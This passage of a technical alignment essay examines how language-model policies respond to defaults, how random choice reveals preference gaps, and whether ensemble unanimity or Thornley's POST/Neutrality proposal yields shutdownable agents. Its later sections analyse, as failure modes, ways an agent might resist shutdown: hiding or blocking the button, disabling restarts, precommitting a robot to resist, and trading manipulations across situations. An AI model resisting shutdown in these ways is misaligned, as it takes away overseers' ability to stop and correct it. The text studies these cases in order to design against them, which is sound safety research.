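for each suggested number $d$. The average pull ranged from 0.15 to 0.70, depending on the game and the wording. It was lowest in both games when the prompt said to "select whatever number you prefer". When the suggestion was to take 18, Llama 3.3 chose 18 with probability 0.99 under a neutral wording and 0.00 under that one. A single wording is therefore not enough for a label swap.

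The pull was stronger when the default conflicted with the model's most likely answer (0.58 on average in the resource game) than when the default matched that answer (0.25). Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, since an answer that already has a probability of 0.7 can gain at most 0.3. The pull was also weaker when the models had 3 numbers to choose from instead of 31, and Dean found a difference in the same direction with people.

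A model may follow a default because it treats the default as good advice, which it sometimes is. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game in which agents pick a basket of prizes after paying to look at some of the contents. The default was always the basket with the most prizes. Offering it raised people's average score from about 161 points to 175. With the default on offer, four of the eight models did better than people, scoring exactly 179.54 each. The identical scores suggest that these models accepted the default every time. The later version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), reports that models respond far more than people to defaults and other nudges, whether this helps or hurts them. Newer reasoning models came closer to human levels only some of the time.

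Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated defaults from advice. For each of 32 everyday decisions, six models estimated the probability that one option was better for the person involved. Some versions labelled an option the status quo or preselected it, with a note that it had been picked at random. Others included a recommendation from an independent adviser who knew the person's circumstances. Jhang could not confirm any effect of the random labels or defaults, but the advice moved all six models' estimates by more than 5 percentage points. This fits the idea that defaults influence models mainly by seeming informative. But the models were judging what was best for someone else, not making a choice, and an unconfirmed effect may still exist. Jhang also notes that earlier studies disagree even about the direction of the effect,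 with some models preferring the status quo and others preferring change.

As in these experiments, a developer can tell the policy that the default was picked at random, so that the policy has no reason to infer that the default is better. The developer can also borrow the practice of running every swap on the initial policy as well as the trained one. If both keep the preselected option 92% of the time, the ensemble has probably not added to this tendency. Unanimity training should increase the rate only on pairs where the ensemble members disagree.

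## What random choice and refusal to choose reveal

When there is no default to keep, a policy whose ensemble members disagree about two options may choose between them at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if and only if it would choose between them at random. They note that if someone picks X 60% of the time, we are inclined to think that she has no preference.

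"Preference" can also mean judging X to be better, or representing it as more rewarding. Thornley and colleagues set these meanings aside because the shutdown problem is mostly about what an agent does. That suits their purpose, but a developer who wants to know why a policy refuses to swap needs more than a behavioral definition, because random choice and preference gaps can each occur without the other.

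### Where the definition and the explanation come apart

An indifferent agent may also choose at random. The definition is meant to cover both indifference and preference gaps, and Thornley and colleagues use sweetenings to tell them apart.

Noise is a harder problem. A language model computes a score $z$ for each possible output and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For two options,

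$$P(X) = \frac{e^{z_X/T}}{e^{z_X/T} + e^{z_Y/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the developer picks when running the model. If the model chooses X 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it chooses X 98% of the time at 0.1, and always at zero. Under the definition, the developer can give the model a preference by turning down the temperature. Any test of randomness therefore has to fix the temperature first. Thornley and colleagues avoided training methods that learn a value for each action and then apply softmax, because every action would keep a noticeable probability and they wanted some to fall to zero.

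Training can also reward randomness directly. Some methods add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities, so that the policy keeps exploring. If the bonus has weight $\tau$, the best policy chooses each option in proportion to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the option's reward. If $\tau = 0.05$ and X's reward is 0.02 higher than Y's, the policy chooses X 60% of the time and still chooses Y 40% of the time.

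The veto agent has a preference gap but never chooses at random. It keeps whichever option it holds, so by the definition its preference reverses whenever its default changes. Similarly, a customer who can't rank a week by the sea against a week in Rome may go to the sea every year out of habit, and her choices look the same as those of someone who prefers the sea.

### Indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation

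Ok and Tserenjigmid consider an agent that chooses many times from menus of different sizes, and work out when its choice frequencies fit one of three simple explanations:

- Indifference: the agent has a complete ranking and picks at random among the options tied for best.
- Indecisiveness: the ranking has gaps, and the agent picks at random among the maximal options, meaning those to which it prefers nothing else on the menu.
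- Experimentation: the agent has a complete ranking and usually picks the best option, but sometimes tries others. It never tries a lower-ranked option more often than a higher-ranked one.

Their examples also apply to A, B and B+, the sweetened version of B. In the last column, the agent ranks B+ first, A second and B third, and tries the second-best option on the menu 10% of the time.

| Menu | Indifferent between A and B | Gap between A and both versions of B | Experimenting |
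|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 50% each | 50% each | A 90%, B 10% |
| A, B+ | B+ always | 50% each | B+ 90%, A 10% |
| B, B+ | B+ always | B+ always | B+ 90%, B 10% |
| A, B, B+ | B+ always | A 50%, B+ 50% | B+ 90%, A 10% |

Indifference can't produce the pattern in the middle column. If the agent were indifferent between A and B and between A and B+, it would also be indifferent between B and B+, but it always picks B+ over B. Thornley and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the kind of agent they want must have preference gaps.

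A preference gap cannot produce the last column either. The experimenting agent sometimes picks B over A and sometimes picks B over B+. If it were choosing among maximal options, these choices would mean that it prefers neither A nor B+ to B. It should then also sometimes pick B from the full menu, but it never does.

Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that two conditions are enough to characterise indecisiveness. First, if the agent sometimes picks an option from a large menu, it must sometimes pick that option from every smaller menu that contains it. Second, if the agent sometimes picks an option over each of the menu's chosen options in pairwise choices, it must sometimes pick that option from the menu too. Indifference requires a stronger second condition, under which sometimes picking the option over any one of those chosen options is enough. The middle column violates this stronger condition,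 because the agent sometimes picks B over A but never picks B from the full menu.

These conditions depend only on which probabilities are zero, and softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. A language model therefore passes the indifference test whatever its preferences are. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that someone who picks x over y 99% of the time also passes, although she more plausibly prefers x and sometimes makes a mistake. They describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

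For a language model, the developer has to use the sizes of the probabilities. Suppose a policy picks A half the time against B and half the time against B+, but picks B+ over B 95% of the time. If softmax were acting on one fixed score for each option, the logarithms of the odds would add up:

$$\ell(B^+, B) = \ell(B^+, A) + \ell(A, B)$$

where $\ell(X, Y)$ is the log-odds of picking X over Y. The right-hand side is zero, so the policy should pick B+ over B only half the time. The observed 95% is a log-odds of 2.9. If the policy also picks B+ more often than B from the full menu, experimentation is ruled out as well, since A would have to tie with both.

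But an agent with a complete ranking could produce the same numbers if it makes more errors when the options are less alike. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that choices from one standard noise model, which adds random errors to a complete set of utilities, always fit some incomplete ranking too. The developer can check for this by testing pairs that are as unlike as A and B but that every ensemble member ranks the same way. If the policy chooses just as randomly on those pairs, disagreement among the members isn't the cause of the randomness.

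### Letting people select several options

Letting people select more than one option reveals indifference more directly than choice frequencies do, because someone who would be happy with either of two things can select both. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, reports an experiment at the University of St Andrews that allowed this. The options were six bundles, each containing two £10 gift cards. Each of 282 people saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles and could select as many as they liked. Half had to select at least one, while the other half could answer "I'm not choosing now".

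At the end, each person received a bundle from one randomly drawn menu, plus some cash that depended on her first decision there:

| First decision | How she got her bundle | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| selected some, and later picked one of those | her pick | £2.40 |
| selected some, but later picked another | her pick | £1.20 |
| selected everything | at random | £2.40 |
| did not choose | her pick | £2.10 |

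Someone with a favourite bundle risks getting a different one if she selects everything, while someone who is indifferent loses nothing. The incentive is weaker for partial selections because, as Gerasimou acknowledges, a person could add a worse bundle without losing money, since she still made the final pick herself.

With two bundles on the menu, people answered as follows:

| Answer | Had to choose | Could decline |
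|---|---|---|
| one bundle | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| both | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| neither | not allowed | 12.0% |

Across menus of all sizes, people selected every option 8.5% of the time when they had to choose and 6.9% of the time when they could decline. Some of those who selected every option when they had to choose may therefore have been unable to decide rather than indifferent.

Gerasimou compared the decisions of 273 people with three rules, leaving out nine who always selected everything or always declined. Under utility maximisation, a person selects every option tied for best. Under undominated choice, she selects every maximal option. Under dominant choice, she selects the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu, and declines if there are none. A rule counted as a good fit if it made no more than 5 mistakes in predicting a person's 50 decisions, with a partly correct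 selection counting as a fraction of a mistake.

| Best-fitting rule | Had to choose | Could decline |
|---|---|---|
| utility maximisation | 61 | 30 |
| undominated choice | 16 | 7 |
| dominant choice | 0 | 37 |
| none fits well | 61 | 61 |

These fits are very unlikely to be due to luck, since the best score among 10,000 simulated people who chose at random was almost 14 decisions away.

Dominant choice clearly separates indifference from a preference gap. If a person is indifferent between two bundles, she selects both or neither whenever both are available. If she can't compare them, she never selects either while the other is on the menu. Of the 37 people who fitted this rule best, 30 had both indifferent pairs and pairs they couldn't compare. Undominated choice separates the two less well, because someone who treats two bundles alike in every menu might be indifferent or might be unable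 to compare them. An observer can therefore learn something from letting people decline to choose that can't be learned from multiple selections alone.

The classification of individuals is less reliable than the overall result. Gerasimou repeated the analysis on the first and second halves of each person's decisions. Among people whose choices fitted a rule well, 50 of the 77 who had to choose had the same best rule in both halves and overall, compared with only 15 of the 74 who could decline. Of those who could decline, 17 moved from a rule with gaps to utility maximisation, and eight moved the opposite way. The 17 may have worked out what they wanted as they went along, which would make their gaps tentative in Sen's sense. A developer who wants to classify a single policy should collect far more than 50 choices, which is easy with software.

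### Letting people put off the choice

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, 2022) tested whether people choose more consistently when they don't have to choose. In two experiments, people saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to pick from each menu, while the other could put off the choice. At the end everyone chose again from one randomly drawn menu, and one person in four won the headset. Winners paid £1 or £0.50 if they had put off that choice, and £4 or £6 if they had changed their minds. In the first experiment people could try the headsets before choosing again, but in the second they learned nothing new.

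Of the 128 people who had to choose, 57% never contradicted themselves. Someone who picked headset X when Y was available and later picked Y when X was available would count as contradicting themselves. Among the 154 people who could put off choices, 71% were consistent. But people who skip menus have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated random choosers who skipped the same menus, and about 10% of these were consistent by luck, compared with almost none of those who answered every menu. Subtracting these rates leaves 57% for people who had to choose and 61% for those who could put off choices, so skipping menus may explain much of the difference.

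A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that indecision matters. The table shows how many people were fully consistent in the least and most indecisive thirds:

| Questionnaire score | Had to choose | Could put it off |
|---|---|---|
| least indecisive third | 70% | 72% |
| most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Having to choose made a large difference to indecisive people but little difference to decisive ones. We would expect this if people with preference gaps choose arbitrarily when they have to answer, though indecisive people may also have skipped more menus.

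For 81% of the people who put off at least one choice, dominant choice fitted better than utility maximisation. This is a weak test, because a utility maximiser never puts off a choice, so every deferral counts against utility maximisation. Dominant choice fitted 30% of the people who put off at least one choice perfectly, which is stronger evidence, although it would also perfectly fit someone who put off every choice.

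People also put off choices for reasons unrelated to comparing options. The first experiment included menus with only one headset, and 58 people put off choosing from at least one of them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis and acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

The same is true of deliberate randomising. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which half the participants repeatedly let a random device choose between two gambles. In a follow-up experiment, about half the people who did this were never willing to pay for it, which fits Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences. About a third always paid a small amount, which suggests they liked randomising for its own sake. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations for such randomising,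 and found that ordinary randomness in choice accounts for most of it and incomplete preferences for only a small part.

### Adapting these methods to a policy

When reading an option's probability from the model, the developer should add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. If the model reasons before it answers, the developer also has to average over many samples, because nearly all the probability may fall on A after one line of reasoning and on B after another.

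The order of the options matters too. People in Gerasimou's experiment chose items nearer the top of the list when they had to choose than when they could decline. A policy that picks whichever option comes first 90% of the time will appear to choose 50/50 if the developer shuffles the order and pools the results. It is better to keep the two orders apart. Let $\ell_1$ be the log-odds of choosing A when A comes first, and $\ell_2$ the log-odds when it comes second. Then

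$$\text{preference for A} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2}, \qquad \text{order effect} = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{2}$$

In this example the preference is 0 and the order effect is 2.2, so the list accounts for everything the policy does.

The developer can also add the answers "either" and "no choice". Each needs a real consequence, because otherwise the policy may only be repeating a polite phrase from its training data. A program could flip a coin after "either", and after "no choice" it could keep both options available for a later round. Menus with one option, or with an option that every member scores highest, serve as controls, because a policy that declines those has learned to decline in general.

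Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, whose design Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe, combined deferral with a sweetening. People could commit to a slightly improved A or a slightly improved B, or they could keep the original A and B open for a week. Someone indifferent between A and B should take one of the improved options, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted keeping both open as a sign of a preference gap.

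This test might miss a gap in a capable policy. Every member scores an improved A now above the original A later, and likewise for B. A policy that plans ahead would therefore commit even if it couldn't rank A against B, unless it expected to learn something by waiting. For the same reason, it wouldn't pay a fee to put off a choice, so the test should make declining free. Even then, a policy that never declines may still have gaps, and it may never decline because "no choice" was not an option during training.

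### Reading a 50/50 choice

Suppose a policy with no default picks B over A half the time, in either order. The developer replaces B with B+, which adds 1 point to both members' scores, and then offers B+ against B as a control. Three kinds of policy would give these results:

| Choice | Gap settled by a coin flip | Indifference | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B+ over A | 50% | 99% | 51% |
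| B+ over B | 99% | 99% | 51% |

(The last two columns apply softmax to the members' average scores, at temperatures of 0.2 and 20.)

If adding the bonus to B raises the rate at which the policy picks it over A from 50% to 99%, the policy was indifferent and the bonus broke the tie. If the rate stays at 50%, the control, a choice between B+ and B, distinguishes the other two explanations. A policy that nearly always picks B+ over B values the bonus but still can't rank B+ against A, while one that picks B+ over B only 51% of the time hardly responds to the bonus.

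Real results will be less tidy. If B+ beats A 53% of the time and beats B 99% of the time, the log-odds are 0.12 and 4.6, so the bonus has less than 3% as much effect against A as against B. A policy may also settle a gap by randomly picking B 70% of the time rather than 50%, as long as small bonuses don't change that rate.

The developer should then raise the bonus. Member 2 scores A five points above B, so a policy that follows unanimity should almost always choose B once the bonus passes 5. If it is still choosing at random at a bonus of 20, it isn't responding to the members' scores on this pair, and their disagreement can't explain its randomness.

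### A policy trained to be random

Randomness is less informative if the developer trained it in. Thornley and colleagues reward agents for varying how long they run, so random choices between trajectory-lengths show that the training worked, but not why the agent chooses that way. A poker player who bluffs a third of the time may care only about winning, and an agent may randomise because that maximises its total reward over a series of runs. Because total reward is a single number, it ranks every series completely. Even then, the agent lacks a preference between the lengths of a single run under the behavioural definition.

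Such agents can show that a policy is able to learn the choice pattern that marks a gap. In one small simulated world, an agent chose at random between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run with a coin worth 2, but reliably chose the long run worth 2 over a long run worth 1. In a second world, another agent chose at random between short and long runs that were both worth 1. These three choices match the pattern in the middle column of the table for A, B and B+. But Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each world, so no single agent has made all three choices. They expect that one agent trained in several worlds would do so.

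Random choice by a policy trained on a unanimous ensemble would be better evidence of a gap, provided its training didn't reward randomness. The policy could still have inherited the randomness from the initial policy, since the common-direction rule leaves a policy at 50/50 if it starts there and the members disagree. The developer can check this on pairs where the initial policy chose about evenly. If training created a preference on those pairs wherever the members agree and left the choice near 50/50 wherever they disagree, the policy's randomness follows the gaps in the unanimity ranking.

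## When ensemble members disagree about shutdown

If a policy's ensemble members disagree about whether a long run is better than a short one, the policy has a genuine preference gap between the two runs, but it may still resist shutdown.

Take two members, L and S. L scores a long run 10 and a short run 0, while S scores them 0 and 4. If the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it and the run is short. The agent can instead resist, perhaps by hiding the button. That cuts the chance to 10%, but it uses time and energy worth 1 point to each member, however long the run turns out to be. The members' average scores are:

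| | Leave the button alone | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8 |
| S | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6 |

L gains 3 points from resisting and S loses 2.6, so unanimity ranks neither option above the other.

### Inertia or permission

If leaving the button alone is the default, the veto rule blocks resistance, because S's score would fall. This result, which looks like what a developer wants, depends entirely on the default. Suppose the agent's computer restarts it after most shutdowns unless the agent turns this feature off, and that the feature has the same odds and drawbacks as resisting. Turning it off would lower L's score from 8 to 5, so the agent leaves it on.

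The default matters even more if the button only sends a request. After a press, the agent can continue, which scores 10 for L and 0 for S, or shut down, which scores 0 for L and 4 for S. S blocks continuing if shutting down is the default, and L blocks shutting down if continuing is. Continuing will often be the default, because a running program normally keeps running until something stops it. Swapping the default before deployment would reveal the problem.

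Maximality has no default to reverse, but it permits the agent to resist shutdown. When ensemble members disagree, they don't unanimously prefer either option, so the agent may choose either. If it chooses by flipping a coin, it will resist half the time.

Replacing unanimity with a single combined score doesn't reliably prevent the agent from resisting shutdown. The members' average score is 3.5 for leaving the button alone and 3.7 for resisting, so an agent that maximizes the average resists. An agent that maximizes the lowest score leaves the button alone, because the lowest score is 2 for that option and −0.6 for resisting. But adding 10 points to both of S's scores, which changes none of S's preferences, raises the lowest scores to 5 for leaving the button alone and 8 for resisting, so this agent then resists too.

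### Why disagreement is not neutrality

Let $m_i$ be the number of points by which member $i$ scores the long run above the short one. If resisting makes the long run more likely by $\delta$ and costs $c$, it changes member $i$'s average score by

$$\delta\, m_i - c$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 1, so a member gains from resisting if it favours the long run by more than 2.5 points. L favours it by 10, and S by −4.

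A neutral agent never gives up anything, however small, to make either a long run or a short run more likely. For unanimity to rule out every such sacrifice, no member may favour either run. Every member would therefore have to give the two runs exactly the same score, so the members could not disagree. This can't hold for every pair of runs, because a member that scored every long run the same as every short run would also score a good long run the same as a bad one, and the agent would have no reason to do its job well. So an ensemble that ranks options by average scores can't make an agent both neutral and useful.

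The veto can fail even when leaving the button alone is the default. Training usually averages over many situations, and the members may gain from a package of changes that they would reject one at a time. Suppose half of all situations are like the one above. In the other half, the scores are reversed, so that L scores a long run 4 and a short run 0, while S scores them 0 and 10. In these reversed situations, the agent can give up 1 point to raise the chance of shutdown from 50% to 90%.

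| | Resists in the first situation | Causes shutdown in the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | +3 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| S | −2.6 | +3 | +0.4 |

A policy that manipulates the shutdown button in both directions leaves both members better off, as the pizza diners' bargain did for the diners. If the initial policy never touches the button, the lowest-gain, floor and common-direction rules would all move it towards this kind of manipulation.

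### Scoring each length separately

The trouble comes from averaging over lengths, because that lets a member count a more likely long run as a gain. A developer can instead compare the options one trajectory-length at a time and ignore how likely each length is. If L judges long runs and S judges short ones, the comparison becomes:

| If the run is | Leave the button alone | Resist |
|---|---|---|
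| long | 10 | 9 |
| short | 4 | 3 |

Resisting is worse in both rows. (L's score for the short run and S's for the long run also fall, from 0 to −1.) An agent that requires unanimity across lengths now prefers to leave the button alone, so the default stops mattering:

| Rule | Ranking by average scores | Ranking by length |
|---|---|---|
| veto rule, leaving the button alone is the default | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
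| veto rule, resisting is the default | resists | leaves it alone |
| maximality | may do either | leaves it alone |

The bargain across situations disappears too, because causing shutdown also loses a point at each length. Making long runs more valuable doesn't restore it. A bonus of 100 on every long run changes the first comparison to 110 against 109, which is still a difference of one point.

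Ranking by length gives the agent no reason to obey a shutdown request it has already received. At that point, continuing leads to a long run and shutting down leads to a short one, so there is no shared length at which to compare them. The developer has to build the button so that it stops the agent directly, or train the agent separately to obey the signal.

### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley (2025) builds on the same idea in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He proposes that the agent should have preferences between many runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

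Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose randomly between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a competent agent never faces a choice between a run that is certainly long and one that is certainly short. Each option is a lottery that gives every length some probability. If an agent gave a length zero probability, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept absurd bets against that length. Leaving the button alone and resisting are therefore "same-length lotteries", meaning that they make the same lengths possible, with different odds.

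The argument from POST to an agent that doesn't resist has three steps, each of which needs further conditions:

| Step | Added conditions |
|---|---|
| from trajectories to lotteries | Negative Dominance, Acyclicity, Non-Arbitrariness |
| from lotteries to Neutrality | no paying to shift probability between unranked options |
| from Neutrality to not resisting | resisting is costly, Maximality |

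The first step extends POST to lotteries, so the agent should have preferences only between lotteries that make exactly the same lengths possible. If two lotteries share no possible length, this follows from POST and Negative Dominance. Negative Dominance requires an agent that prefers one lottery to another to prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. POST rules out that preference because the two results would differ in length, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

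Lotteries that share some lengths but not others are harder. Non-Arbitrariness deals with them by supposing that the agent has at least one preference of this kind. It should then also have one in the clearest cases, where the first option is very likely to give a better result and never gives a worse one. Thornley shows that this leads to a cycle. In the table, three equally likely states of the world determine what each option pays, and the second number is the length of the run:

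| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$3, 1 | \$3, 1 | \$3, 1 |
| B | \$2, 1 | \$2, 1 | \$5, 2 |
| C | \$1, 1 | \$4, 2 | \$4, 2 |
| D | \$3, 2 | \$3, 2 | \$3, 2 |
| E | \$5, 1 | \$2, 2 | \$2, 2 |
| F | \$4, 1 | \$4, 1 | \$1, 2 |

A has a higher payoff than B in states 1 and 2, where the lengths match, and the agent can't compare them in state 3. If a two-thirds chance of a better result is enough for a preference, the agent prefers A to B. For the same reason, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. Acyclicity rules out this cycle, so the agent can't have preferences of this kind. If the agent needs a chance higher than two thirds, a larger table produces the same kind of cycle.

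The second step uses a condition that Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Write two lotteries as

$$X = p_1X_1 + \dots + p_nX_n, \qquad Y = q_1Y_1 + \dots + q_nY_n$$

where every probability is above 0 and below 1. Suppose the agent has no preference among $X_1, \dots, X_n$. Suppose also that it prefers at least one $X_i$ to the matching $Y_i$, and for every other $i$ either prefers $X_i$ or is indifferent. Then it must prefer $X$ to $Y$. The two lotteries may have different odds, but since the agent doesn't care which $X_i$ it gets, better odds of one of them can't make up for worse results.

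In Thornley's example, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your free flavour. You have no preference between the flavours, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. You would refuse, whether you are indifferent between the flavours or unable to compare them. Someone who happily spun the wheel on Monday but paid to bias it on Tuesday would be behaving very strangely.

Neutrality then follows. Let $X_i$ be what lottery $X$ gives if the run has the $i$-th possible length, and define $Y_i$ in the same way. The agent has no preference among the $X_i$, because their lengths differ. So if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ at every length and better at one, the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, whatever the odds of each length. Neutrality means that the agent won't accept a worse result at some length to change how long it is likely to run.

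The last step assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has some way of not resisting that is at least as good at every length and better at one. Thornley expects this to hold in almost all situations, because the agent could use the time, energy and computing power that resisting takes for whatever it values instead. Neutrality then makes the agent prefer not resisting. Maximality, which permitted resistance when the members disagreed, now forbids it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents towards POST in *Towards shutdownable agents* and describe the link from Neutrality to not resisting as theorised.

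### Useful agents and complete preferences

Ranking by length leaves many ordinary choices undecided. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user \$1 now or invest and earn \$3 later. Taking the \$1 is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Neutrality doesn't determine which to choose, and an agent that settled all such cases by a coin flip would invest poorly.

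Thornley therefore adds further conditions and derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+. Under this principle, the agent gives each length a fixed weight, adds up the weighted scores, and ignores how its own actions change the odds of each length. With equal weights in the worked example, leaving the button alone scores 10 + 4 = 14 and resisting scores 9 + 3 = 12. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes, although its beliefs about this may be accurate.

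An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over lotteries that make the same lengths possible, and Thornley expects it to face only choices between such lotteries in deployment. A sweetening test on realistic choices would therefore find no preference gap, even though gaps in training made the agent neutral. To find the gaps, the developer has to offer the agent choices between runs of different, fixed lengths, which is easiest in a simulation.

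### The doubtful premises

The costly-shifts condition is the premise most open to doubt when an agent's preferences come from an ensemble. In the worked example, members L and S together leave the long and short runs unranked, and both score each run higher without the cost of resisting. The condition therefore requires the agent to prefer leaving the button alone. Unanimity over average scores does not produce that preference, because L would accept the cost of resisting.

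The ice cream example is convincing because a single customer has nothing to gain from the bribe. Suppose instead that the free ice cream is for two children, one who loves vanilla and one who loves pistachio. The family as a whole has no preference between the flavours, but the first child would gladly spend a dollar of the family's money to make vanilla more likely. A policy trained on reward models that disagree is in the same position as the family.

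Thornley also argues that training will instil the condition. For example, if a user doesn't care which of two identical cups of coffee an agent brings, training will stop the agent from bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand one. This argument works if the reward reflects the user's indifference. If L and S supply the reward instead, one of them scores the bribe as a gain, and the unanimity rule doesn't count it as an overall loss.

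Negative Dominance fails for the same reason. Suppose there is also a medium run that L scores 4 and S scores 1. The ensemble has no preference between the medium run and the long one, or between the medium run and the short one. But leaving the button alone gives an even chance of the long or short run, which averages 5 for L and 2 for S. Both members score that lottery above the medium run, so the ensemble prefers it, even though it prefers neither of the lottery's possible results to the medium run. Lederman rejects such preferences, and Francis and Gustafsson defend them. Whoever is right about rational agents, a developer can't assume that a policy trained on average scores satisfies Negative Dominance.

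Thorstad objects to judging each run length separately, and compares the agent to a foolish tax-dodger. The tax-dodger reasons that whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept his money, so he shouldn't pay. He forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar case, in which a shady character asks for \$10 to protect your car. Paying makes sense there because you would rather lose \$10 than have your windscreen smashed. An agent that satisfies POST has no matching preference for a long run in which it gives something up over a short run in which it doesn't, so it overlooks nothing it cares about. This reply is sound for an agent that really has preference gaps. But if a policy has even a slight preference for longer runs, giving something up to make a longer run more likely can be sensible, just as paying is for the car owner. Thorstad also objects that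 an agent that ignores the odds of a longer run can perform worse, which makes it less useful.

Thornley accepts that ignoring the odds of early shutdown makes agents reckless. Suppose an agent can add \$1 to its user's account legally or steal \$2, and will then earn another \$100 if it is still running. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. A neutral agent that cares only about the user's balance steals, because the balance ends up \$1 higher than it would have legally, whether or not shutdown comes early. Thornley replies that the agent then lets people shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft.

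### When resisting is not costly

The claim that resisting shutdown always uses resources also has exceptions, which Thornley discusses. An agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is the most convenient. Blocking the button this way uses no resources that the agent could have spent better, so no alternative does better than building there at every trajectory length. Thornley regards this kind of blocking as accidental, and suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

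In another case, the length of the run is evidence about something else. If an agent resists and is still running later, it may conclude that it is powerful and can make more paperclips than it thought:

| | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Chance of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist with many resources | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Resist with few resources | 0 | 11 | 10.01% |

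Resisting is now worse if the run is short but better if it is long, so Neutrality no longer forbids it. Thornley points out that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent therefore prefers the feeble attempt in the last row, which barely changes its chance of survival, to the serious one. He also expects agents to be less sure of people's willingness to let them run than of their own power, so surviving without resistance would be better news for them than surviving after resisting. Both replies are guesses about what future agents will believe. Thornley adds that people can make resistance less attractive, for example by training agents to dislike it, even if only weakly and inconsistently.

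The third exception involves plans made in advance. Suppose an agent is about to see a coin toss. After heads it expects to be shut down early, but would earn \$3 more if it weren't. After tails it will run long and earn nothing more. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads:

| | Short run | Long run, \$3 more | Long run, nothing more |
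|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Build the robot | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The agent has already earned \$2. If the run is long, it can expect a total of \$2.50 without the robot and about \$3.33 with it. If the run is short, it gets \$2 either way. A neutral agent builds the robot if it is free, even though it would refuse to pay for resistance after seeing heads. Thornley replies that binding oneself in advance also has a cost, which removes the incentive if it is large enough.

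This happens because the agent violates independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third one shouldn't reverse a preference between them. An agent that violates independence can lose money through a series of trades, and might change its own preferences to prevent this. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. He also argues that a neutral agent would make them in the way that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

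### Why ordinary ensembles are poor material

Even the inertia in the first example requires a member like S that scores the short run higher than the long run, or at least not much lower. A typical ensemble may not have one. An agent with more time can usually finish more of its task, and reward models trained on similar comparisons may all have learned to score finished work higher. If S is replaced with a member that scores a long run 6 and a short run 1, resisting raises that member's average from 3.5 to 4.5 and L's from 5 to 8, so the veto rule approves resistance even when leaving the button alone is the default.

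Adding members helps only if they can disagree. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of favouring the long run by enough to justify resisting shutdown. All five members of an ensemble would favour resistance about 33% of the time if they learned independently, but 80% of the time if they all inherited the same tendency from shared data. Afrin and Shihab's result about shared errors implies that one could not tell from the scores alone whether that tendency is a bias.

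An ensemble that does disagree has a second weakness, which is that its gaps are only as wide as the members' margins. S favours the short run by 4 points. Give the long run a bonus of $s$ on both members' scales, perhaps because the agent has found a more valuable task, and resisting changes their averages by

$$\text{L: } 0.4(10 + s) - 1, \qquad \text{S: } 0.4(s - 4) - 1$$

| Bonus on the long run | L's gain from resisting | S's gain from resisting | Unanimity |
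|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2.6 | gap |
| 4 | 4.6 | −1 | gap |
| 6.5 | 5.6 | 0 | resist |
| 10 | 7 | 1.4 | resist |

When the bonus is above 4, both members prefer the long run itself. At 6.5 or more, both also prefer resisting to leaving the button alone, whatever the default, so the agent becomes willing to resist when it has the most to gain from running on. A sweetening test with small bonuses would find a real preference gap but miss this willingness to resist. POST requires gaps that no bonus can close.

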